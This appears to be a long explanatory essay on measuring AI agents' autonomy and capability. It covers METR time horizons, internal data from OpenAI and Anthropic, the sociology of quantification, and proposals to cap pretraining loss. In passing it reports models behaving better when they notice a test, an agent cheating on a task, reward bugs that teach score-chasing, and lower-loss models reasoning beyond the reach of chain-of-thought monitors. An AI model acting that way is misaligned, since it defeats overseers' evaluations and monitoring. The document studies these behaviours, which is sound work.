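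An unassisted success rate also leaves out much of what makes agents useful. If a researcher corrects an agent once and it then completes an afternoon's work, the researcher may have saved most of the afternoon, but the task doesn't count as an unassisted success. In the September study, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same study that it had an "automated research intern" capable of some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, since its definition of an intern includes working under human direction.

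Researchers seem to value the agents despite the failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people. Given a hypothetical choice, the median respondent was willing to give up 40% of the people on their team to use frontier agents for three months. Researchers also complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

### Are real horizons tens of times shorter?

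The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam estimates test horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using the 80% success level.

| Source of the projected horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
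|---|---|---|
| Index scores of matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast | 111 times | 114 times |
| Estimate for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them, while real work is messier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says people remain involved, although AI is automating some parts of it.

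Naam records three replies from critics. One is that the index is a poor basis for estimating time horizons, which METR's own measurements can largely settle. METR puts the 50% horizon of recent models at about 40 hours, a working week. Since 80% horizons have been roughly 4 to 11 times shorter than 50% horizons, their 80% horizon should be between 4 and 10 hours. Naam's 26.7 hours is therefore probably too high, and so are the ratios of 133 and 177. But 4 to 10 hours is still 20 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes. At the 50% level, 40 hours is 18 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's October figures.

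Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Public data cannot show whether it is, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But a large lead would not explain the gap at OpenAI, because one of the models with a week-long test horizon is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's researchers were probably using models of about that strength by October.

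Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* assesses agents' work differently, by tracking how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised, and none of the work reached AL5. These figures are shares of work at each level of AI involvement, not success rates by task length, so they can't be converted into a time horizon.

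The remaining reply is that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in somebody else's system, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. Such requests cap the success rate, which lowers an 80% horizon most. If 30% of OpenAI's October tasks were impossible, success on the possible ones would be 66% and 50% in the two groups, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 1 hour 20 minutes. That nearly fivefold increase would close only part of a 33-fold gap. OpenAI could find out how much this matters by having researchers check a sample of the failures.

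A difference in units could explain more. METR's hours measure how long a task takes skilled people who are new to a project. On code that METR's own engineers maintained, those engineers worked 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors. OpenAI's September study describes its estimates only as the time "a human" would take. If those estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, an OpenAI hour represents much more work than a METR hour. The next table converts a 40-hour METR horizon into hours for people who know the code and uses a slope of 0.7 to predict success.

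| Task length at OpenAI | No conversion | Insiders 5 times faster | Insiders 18 times faster | OpenAI's October figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 86% | 67% | 46% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 80% | 56% | 34% | 35% |

The close match in the last two columns is partly luck, because 18 is the top of a range METR found on its own code and the slope is only illustrative. Still, the calculation shows that a difference in units could account for much of the gap, and possibly all of it at the 50% level. OpenAI could test this by timing insiders and newcomers on a sample of the tasks its researchers delegate. Until someone does, Naam's ratios are good evidence that a "40-hour" test horizon doesn't mean 40 hours of an experienced researcher's work, but weaker evidence that the tests exaggerate what agents can do.

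### How independently agents work in practice

Success rates don't show how often people let agents work alone. Anthropic's February 2026 study of exercised autonomy examined this using two kinds of data. In Claude Code sessions, Anthropic could follow whole jobs, but mostly in programming. It also analysed nearly a million single actions, such as running code or sending a message, taken by agents that customers had built on its models. These actions cover many more kinds of use, but Anthropic could not reliably link them into jobs.

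Agents worked alone for longer in only a small minority of Claude Code turns. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length, while the median turn stayed close to 45 seconds for several months. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January, although the models had presumably not become less capable. Anthropic suggests that this may be because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

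Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt more. According to Anthropic, this is because new users check each action in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The explanation is plausible, but it partly rests on comparing different people, since users who distrusted the agent may have given up before their 750th session. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder jobs, which would need more human input regardless of how carefully they supervised the agent.

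Claude Code also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while people most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%).

Among customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of them. That would mean people supervise individual actions less closely on longer jobs, where agents have more chances to go wrong.

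### Why capability and exercised autonomy diverge

Most tasks people give agents are much shorter than the agents' time horizons. A model that could do a five-hour job may need only 45 seconds when somebody asks it to rename a variable.

People also let agents work alone when mistakes would do little harm, whether or not the work is difficult. On Anthropic's 10-point ratings, routine checks of a computer system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. A simple reminder program can therefore exercise more autonomy than a far more capable agent handling chemicals.

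Companies can change how much autonomy an agent exercises without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it stopped requiring approval of each command by default in Claude Code. They can also become more cautious while models improve. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of companies that use autonomous agents. The share that either let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks or were preparing to do so within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it covers only one month and the survey combines practice with plans, but a fall in capability is very unlikely to have caused the drop.

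Anthropic thinks there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Its best evidence is that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. OpenAI's figures suggest that this overhang is limited. If agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, users are often right to keep stepping in on such tasks. There is probably more room for autonomy in short, routine work, where people spend time approving harmless commands.

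Neither capability nor exercised autonomy is a reliable proxy for the other, because a weak agent may run unattended and a powerful agent's users may check everything it does. Records of such careful use cannot show a security team what the powerful agent could do if somebody removed the checks. An accident investigator needs to know who was watching the agent, which a capability test cannot show. At Anthropic, for example, monitoring is mostly automated. IT之家 reports that one monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions in August, and that another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50.

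## What does the sociology of quantification object to?

Sociologists of quantification study how people produce numbers and what happens when others rely on them. They object to putting different qualities on a single scale because they think it changes how people think about those qualities, and then how they act. This objection would still apply if METR corrected every task time and benchmark makers repaired every faulty scorer. The sociologists' main texts concern dams, accounting and law schools, and most are older than today's AI agents.

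### Turning kinds into amounts

In the 1990s, the American sociologist Wendy Espeland and her colleagues argued that commensuration, the use of a common measure, turns a difference in kind into a difference in amount. Suppose a teacher gives 62 to an essay that is original but careless and 68 to one that is tidy but dull. An admissions officer who sees only the marks learns that the second essay scored six points higher, but not that the first student had better ideas. The officer may still prefer the marks, because nobody can read ten thousand essays. But whoever chooses the common measure decides which information is kept, and so has some power over everyone who depends on the result.

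Some people deny that certain things belong on a common scale. Espeland describes such a case in *Legally Mediated Identity*. For more than 40 years, the US Bureau of Reclamation planned to build Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in Arizona. The dam would have flooded most of the small reservation where the Yavapai people had lived since 1903. Officials could count the land as a cost and offer compensation, but many Yavapai compared selling it to selling one's mother. They thought it was wrong to put any price on the land.

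The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly argued that someone who would sell a friend for the right sum has not understood what a friend is. An official who enters something people consider beyond price in a table of costs and benefits has already rejected this view, usually without arguing against it. The political scientist McCool, reviewing Espeland's book on the dam, quotes her phrase for attempting this, "to commensurate the incommensurable".

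The government never built Orme Dam, however, and McCool credits both the tribe and a group of "number-crunching bureaucrats" who had become alienated from their own agency, so the case does not simply set people against numbers. The dam's supporters had treated it as an article of faith, and officials who insisted on comparing it with the alternatives were a threat to them.

Espeland and her colleagues later distinguished numbers that only mark things, such as those on football jerseys, from numbers that commensurate. People can easily mistake one for the other. SAE once called its driving automation levels nominal, which would make them marks, but much of the public reads them as amounts of progress.

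### Numbers in place of trust

In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter explains why people accept such numbers. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) restates his argument that experts insist on impersonal rules when their colleagues or the wider public distrust their judgment. People who know each other well can rely on unwritten skill and reputation, but experts who have to convince strangers need a method that strangers can inspect. Porter therefore calls quantification "a technology of distance".

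High-energy physicists, by contrast, depend on detailed knowledge of each other's reliability and treat formal safeguards such as refereed publication as secondary, according to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology.

American accountants had less freedom. In the 1920s and 1930s some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead investors, and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's professional opinion. Regulators wanted standard categories and largely got them. Porter takes this as a sign that the profession was weak, since a stronger one could have kept its discretion.

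The US Army Corps of Engineers is Porter's main example of how outside pressure produces a method. A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if it found that benefits exceeded costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack the figures. The Corps had to explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates.

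A dispute between the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation caused more trouble. Both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive said that the choice of agency should depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. The agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory answers. They fought openly for more than a decade, and the government responded by moving towards uniform methods.

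People who make decisions about AI are also strangers to the experts. A minister can't inspect a model and has good reason to discount the developer's opinion of it. A time horizon that METR calculates using a published procedure is easier to defend in parliament than a statement that some engineers find the model impressive. Porter explains why such a number carries authority, but it could still be wrong.

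Experts also exercise more discretion than is visible in the finished number. Porter remarks that accountants make many judgments while appearing to do routine sums. METR's staff similarly have to choose the tasks, estimate the length of the longest ones and decide how to count a run in which the agent cheated. A minister who quotes the time horizon relies on all of these judgments, probably without knowing about them.

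### What rankings did to law schools

The best-known evidence that public numbers change behaviour comes from American law schools. *U.S. News & World Report* ranks them by a single score, which combines reputation surveys with figures such as admission test results, graduates' employment and spending. Espeland and Sauder studied the effects in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), mainly by interviewing administrators and faculty. Their subject was reactivity, a term they borrowed from research methods, where it means that people change their behaviour because someone is observing or measuring them. Experimenters treat this as a source of error.

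They identified two mechanisms, one of which is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Two schools may be almost equally good, but one ranks slightly higher, perhaps by chance. Applicants with strong test scores then choose that school, which raises its average score, and the average counts towards the next ranking. Reputation surveys have a similar effect, because a respondent who knows little about a distant school may fall back on its last rank. Over a few years, these effects create a real difference between the two schools.

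The other mechanism is commensuration. A law school that trains lawyers for small towns and one that trains academics have different aims, but a single ranking makes the first look like a weaker version of the second. Deans, students and employers start to compare schools they would previously have seen as different kinds of institution, and pay attention to tiny gaps in rank.

Law schools responded by moving resources and by gaming the formula. Some spent more of their scholarship money on applicants with high test scores, leaving less for applicants in financial need. Some sent glossy brochures to the people who filled in the reputation surveys. Others placed applicants with low scores in part-time programmes, which the formula did not count at the time.

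Interviews alone are weak evidence that the rankings caused a decision, because an administrator might blame the rankings for an unpopular choice that the school would have made anyway. But statistical work supports the interviews, as Sauder and Lancaster found in *Do Rankings Matter?* that the rankings significantly affected the admissions decisions of both applicants and schools. *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, the AAUP's review of Espeland and Sauder's later book on the subject, calls the book's picture fairly grim.

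An AI company could benefit from the same feedback. If its model leads a capability index by a point or two, the company may attract more customers, engineers and investors, and can then buy more computing power for the next model. This is plausible even without a study like those of law schools, but the size of the effect is unknown, and companies also attract investors for reasons unrelated to an index.

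### Studies of AI benchmarks

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson applied similar ideas to AI research in 2024, using interviews and computational analysis. They describe how AI researchers lost much of their funding in the 1980s, after which the US government steered the field towards measurable progress on benchmarks. This fits Porter's pattern, since funders who had lost confidence in researchers' opinions could now compare scores. Benchmarks helped newcomers join the field quickly and gave everyone a clear sign of success. But Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks also produced an "epistemic monoculture", in which researchers had little incentive to explore ideas that would not soon raise a score. Benchmarks are probably not the only cause, because deep learning also worked extremely well, and researchers would have crowded into it under most systems of evaluation.

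Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* They emphasise that benchmarks help shape AI, because developers train and adjust their models with the tests in mind. To illustrate the effort involved, they cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on one reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. Benchmarks are also becoming more consequential because the EU's AI Act gives them a role in deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk.

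The review is a good guide to what critics say, but it can't show how common the problems are. Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critical papers, followed the references in both directions, and kept only works that were mainly about benchmarks' faults. They left out papers that propose new benchmarks, whose makers tend to think more highly of benchmarking.

Two works from 2026 object to single scores of AI systems' values. One is Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which cites a chart from Anthropic that combined helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one accuracy figure. Johnson argues that such measures help create what people take a model to be, and proposes reporting the spread of a model's responses instead of a single verdict.

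*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells James Scott's history of scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters who measured a forest by its timber began planting trees in regular rows and clearing away everything else. Timber production rose, and other countries copied the method. Several generations passed before it became clear that the lost undergrowth, insects and leaf litter had kept the soil healthy. Recording only timber did no damage until the foresters rebuilt the forest to match their simplified records.

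These works deal with benchmarks in general or with human values. Among studies of autonomous machines, the sociologists' criticism of the levels of driving automation comes closest to the same objection. Applying the objection to scores of AI agents' autonomy is therefore an inference, and it is better supported for some parts of the objection than for others.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

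Critics often run three claims together. Somebody can accept one and reject the others, so it helps to set out the premises of each.

| Claim | Premises | Conclusion about a single autonomy score |
|---|---|---|
| A summary loses information | Agents that differ in some property can have the same score. Some decisions depend on that property. | The score alone is not enough for those decisions. |
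| The merged qualities share no common measure | Adding qualities together requires a rate of exchange between them. Neither the facts about agents nor an agreed purpose supplies one. | The total is not an amount of anything, and some rankings depend only on the rate that somebody chose. |
| Measuring changes what people measure | People with something at stake learn how the score works. Some ways of improving it leave the intended property unchanged. | A score that began as a good guide can become a poor one. |

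For AI agents, the qualities at issue include permission (granted autonomy), skill (agentic capability), initiative (self-initiation) and accountability, which depends on whether people can find out what an agent did, correct it and make somebody answer for it. These qualities differ in kind. For example, an owner can grant or withdraw permission in a moment, but can't grant skill that way.

The loss of information is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator rates each of the four qualities from 1 to 5, counting accountability in reverse so that 5 means nobody can check the agent. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible combinations but only 17 possible totals, from 4 to 20. The commonest total, 12, covers 85 different combinations. Two of them are:

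| | Permission | Skill | Initiative | Freedom from checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Agent B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 12 |

Agent A is an expert with very few permissions, and nobody checks its work. Agent B is incompetent, starts jobs on its own, and has wide permissions and close supervision. A manager would have to do completely different things to make each one safer.

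The second claim concerns the weights. Suppose agent C has a skill of 4 and a permission level of 2, agent D has a skill of 2 and a permission level of 3, and the two are otherwise equal. C scores as more autonomous if a point of skill counts for more than half a point of permission, and D does if it counts for less. No experiment on the agents could determine which weight is right, because the disagreement is about what people mean by "autonomous".

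This claim applies much less to measures of capability alone. A time horizon doesn't measure permission, so it mixes capability with permission only if a reader takes the hours to mean autonomy. A capability index does combine different abilities, but models that are good at one tend to be good at the others, so most reasonable weights give similar rankings. We have less reason to expect capability and permission to increase together, because developers improve capability while customers often set permissions.

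A stronger version of the claim resembles the Yavapai's position. If a regulator accepts any agent with a total of 12 or less, an agent that nobody can check still qualifies as long as its other ratings add up to 7 or less. The regulator could weight accountability more heavily, but someone who believes that people must always be able to stop an agent wants this to be a condition, however harmless the agent looks in other respects.

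The third claim is about how developers, buyers and regulators react to measurement, so it needs evidence of their behaviour. The finding that some models act better when they recognise a test also concerns reactions to measurement, but the sociologists mean reactions by people. The nearest precedent for autonomy scores is the Defense Science Board's complaint that programme managers had turned levels of autonomy into development targets.

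### How far the replies succeed

People have to choose between unlike things whether or not anyone measures them. A hospital that can afford one agent must pick one, and in doing so it treats one combination of skill, permission and oversight as better than another. This is a good answer to the claim that the qualities share no common measure, provided that the chooser has a definite purpose. An insurer might care only about the expected cost of an agent's mistakes:

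expected loss per job = chance of a mistake × chance that nobody catches it × cost of an uncaught mistake

| Imaginary agent | Chance of a mistake | Chance nobody catches it | Cost if uncaught | Expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a sandbox | 10% | 20% | $500 | $10 |
| More capable, works on live systems | 2% | 50% | $20,000 | $200 |

Skill mostly affects the first factor, oversight the second and permission the third, so the insurer can express all three in dollars. The second agent makes a fifth as many mistakes but costs 20 times as much to insure. A weighted average of the three qualities would miss that added skill is worth more in some agents than in others. Halving the chance of a mistake would save $5 a job with the first agent and $100 with the second, but an extra point of skill adds the same amount to any agent's weighted average.

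A general autonomy score has no such purpose. A safety inspector and a company looking for a useful assistant would combine the same qualities differently, and both would be right. The insurer's formula also covers only harms that someone will put a price on, so it doesn't resolve the objection of a person who treats human control as a requirement.

Choosing does not always require a common unit, either. In *Realms of Value*, Trainor (2006) studied a dispute over a national monument in Utah and proposes that people see values as incommensurable because the values belong to different realms, each with its own idea of what valuing something means. For such conflicts, Trainor turns to collaborative discussion. A hospital committee could likewise discuss two AI agents and choose one without creating a scale that could rank a third.

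Words lose information too. An official who calls an agent "fairly autonomous" combines the same qualities as a five-level scale does, but nobody can see how. The judgment that a number replaces may also have been poor. Before outsiders challenged the Corps of Engineers, its projects went through congressional committees whose members wanted dams for their own districts and rarely questioned the calculations. So although numbers lose information, that is a weak argument for going back to unaided judgment. If a summary leaves out something that a decision depends on, the decision-maker needs more information, whether in words or numbers.

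Experienced users seem to understand this. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. Most used the scores to compare models. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment, and people in product and policy work often ran their own tests. The sample is small, entirely American and partly recruited through participants' own contacts. A minister or journalist has less time and knowledge than these practitioners and is more likely to take a single number at face value.

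Public numbers also help outsiders check experts. The electricity companies and railways won few of their disputes with the Corps, but they made it much harder for the agency to defend decisions on its own authority. Similarly, because METR published its methods and results, statisticians could test the shape of its curve and a critic could object to how it paid its human participants. They could not have done this with a bare statement that AI is improving quickly.

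Another advantage of fixed rules is that they apply to everyone. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview in Triple Canopy, Porter says that experts left to themselves would make adjustments and exceptions when they seemed necessary. An evaluator with that freedom might use it wisely, or might make an exception for a powerful company's model.

This is a strong reply to anyone who reads Porter's history as a case against numbers, but it supports publishing the calculations more than it supports using a single score. A car's driving level is public, yet an outsider can't check it by testing the car. A number is also less useful as a check when each organisation calculates its own. Companies that measure their models with private versions of a capability index are in much the same position as the two agencies on the Kings River.

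A measure can omit a great deal and still show a trend. A baby's monthly weight leaves out nearly everything else about the baby, but a steady fall is a good reason to investigate. Similarly, reanalysis changed METR's individual time horizons considerably but barely affected their doubling time. This largely answers the claim about lost information for questions about direction and pace, as long as the relation between the number and what it leaves out stays fairly stable.

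Reactivity can break that relation. If developers start training their models on tasks like METR's, the time horizon may rise faster than the models' ability at other work, and the trend line will look as smooth as before. None of the other replies solves this problem. Decision-makers who have to compare agents still need a score that nobody has gamed, and publishing how a score is produced makes it easier to game as well as to check.

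People sometimes want a measure to change behaviour, though. Hardy and colleagues recount how the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a standard test of speech-to-text systems in the 1980s, which let researchers see quickly whether a change had helped. Developers who improved their scores were mostly building better speech recognition, as the agency had hoped. Similarly, a benchmark of bug fixes works as intended if it leads companies to build agents that fix bugs. Reactivity does harm when the easiest way to raise a score differs from the way the measure's makers intended, as when a law school moved weak applicants to a part-time programme instead of improving its teaching.

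Scores that include permission are especially vulnerable to this, because a developer can change permissions far more easily than skill. Changing an approval setting takes minutes, while training a more capable model takes months and a great deal of computing power, and some of that effort usually produces real ability. Without otherwise changing the agent, a developer can remove an approval step if buyers reward high levels of autonomy, or add an approval button if a regulator penalises them. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all such requests, so the new button might change the agent's level and almost nothing else.

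## What happens when one number is used to limit AI development?

Developers have more at stake when a score decides what they may build next than when it only ranks their products. In November 2026, AI companies were debating two numbers for limiting development. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Anthropic had to judge whether it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold depends on how fast AI is making its models improve.

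### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It then learns to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage.

To measure the loss, a developer gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

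loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token. If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss is about 1.03. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.8 here. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

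*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training in prediction, so loss is the measure to track. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

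Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

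Loss has some advantages over benchmarks for this purpose. It covers a broad range of abilities, is slow to saturate, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Companies' figures are hard to compare. A loss of 0.7 is not tied to any test that a regulator could act on, such as whether a model can break into a bank's computers. Loss does not measure progress made outside pretraining. Loss also has a floor, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low that floor is.

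### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's figure for Claude 1, from 2023, is 0.313. On OpenAI's scale, that would put an obsolete model far beyond the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities.

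How a company divides text into tokens also matters. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one company splits the paragraph into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the models' losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any common limit.

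This problem looks solvable. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for tokens is not hard, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference in the example. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set, but it would need access to models that companies normally keep secret. OpenAI's own curve may need checking too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that the curve may not correct for a change after GPT-4 in how OpenAI's models split text, and notes that OpenAI admits to using little held-out data.

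### Progress that loss misses

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Under an imaginary cap of 0.89 |
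|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |

The cap would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Nearly all the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their AECI scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

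The mismatch between loss and capability lasted for years at OpenAI. Mowshowitz observes that the company's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. More recently, the mismatch has reversed. 凤凰网 reports a METR analysis which found that OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index. A regulator therefore can't tell how much capability has risen from how far loss has fallen.

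Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress a cap would leave untouched. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one. The analysis then fitted a straight-line formula:

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The value of c, the yearly gain among models with equally good pretraining, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so capability at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). At those rates, a 10-point gain that normally takes nine months would take about 17 months under a cap.

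The formula fits well (R² = 0.90), and the result hardly changes whether Ivanov measures perplexity on code, web text or other material. But 19 models is a small sample, and c includes the effects of everything else that changed over time, including any training aimed at the benchmarks in the index. Ivanov also doubts how far the estimate applies to the leading closed models, especially once a cap is in force. Companies would then put more effort into later training, which could make progress faster than 52%. But progress could be slower if later training has diminishing returns without better pretraining.

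### Where a cap would send the effort

Kaplan expects a cap on loss to push companies towards smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning. Companies could also move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the cap would not apply.

Kaplan thinks this could make AI less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in just one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He also compares four models that went through later training at the same time. Misbehaviour in automated audits was lower in the models with larger and stronger pretraining, falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. He calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

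OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. It has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less evidence for monitors that read the chain of thought. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the monitors to improve along with the models. The two companies therefore disagree about whether better pretraining makes a model of a given capability more or less dangerous, and there is too little published evidence to settle the question.

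Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warn that researchers under a cap would keep discovering better training methods without using them in the largest runs. Capability could then jump if somebody stole those methods or a company abandoned the limit. They also think it's plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the cap.

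They still conclude that a cap would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development. Most of their objections show that a cap is incomplete, and a temporary delay can be worth having. They would like a cap much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerating progress

The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is based on the speed of progress rather than a level of capability. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met only if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from growth in computing power or other inputs.

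Anthropic's earlier evidence on automated research relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and thought the results showed little about overall risk, because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. The company has since also used AECI, which it adapted from Epoch AI's code by adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. AECI scores are not directly comparable with those on the public index.

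For 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) give the main results, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Current rate divided by earlier rate |
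|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The threshold of 2 falls inside the main interval, so the index can't show which side of it Anthropic is on. The interval also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range mostly by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The choice of assumption matters because "twice as fast" depends on distances on the index rather than the order of the models.

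Speeds measured over short periods are also noisy. According to 凤凰网's figures, Anthropic's unreleased models gained 6 points between August and September 2026, a rate of 72 points a year. They gained 4.5 points over the next two months, a rate of 27 points a year.

The choice of baseline is just as important. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is. A near-doubling can also happen without AI doing the research, as it did in Epoch AI's public index around April 2024. The policy includes a condition about causes to exclude such cases.

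METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, it would be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate, which is reasonable because they could follow an account of how AI speeds up research. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

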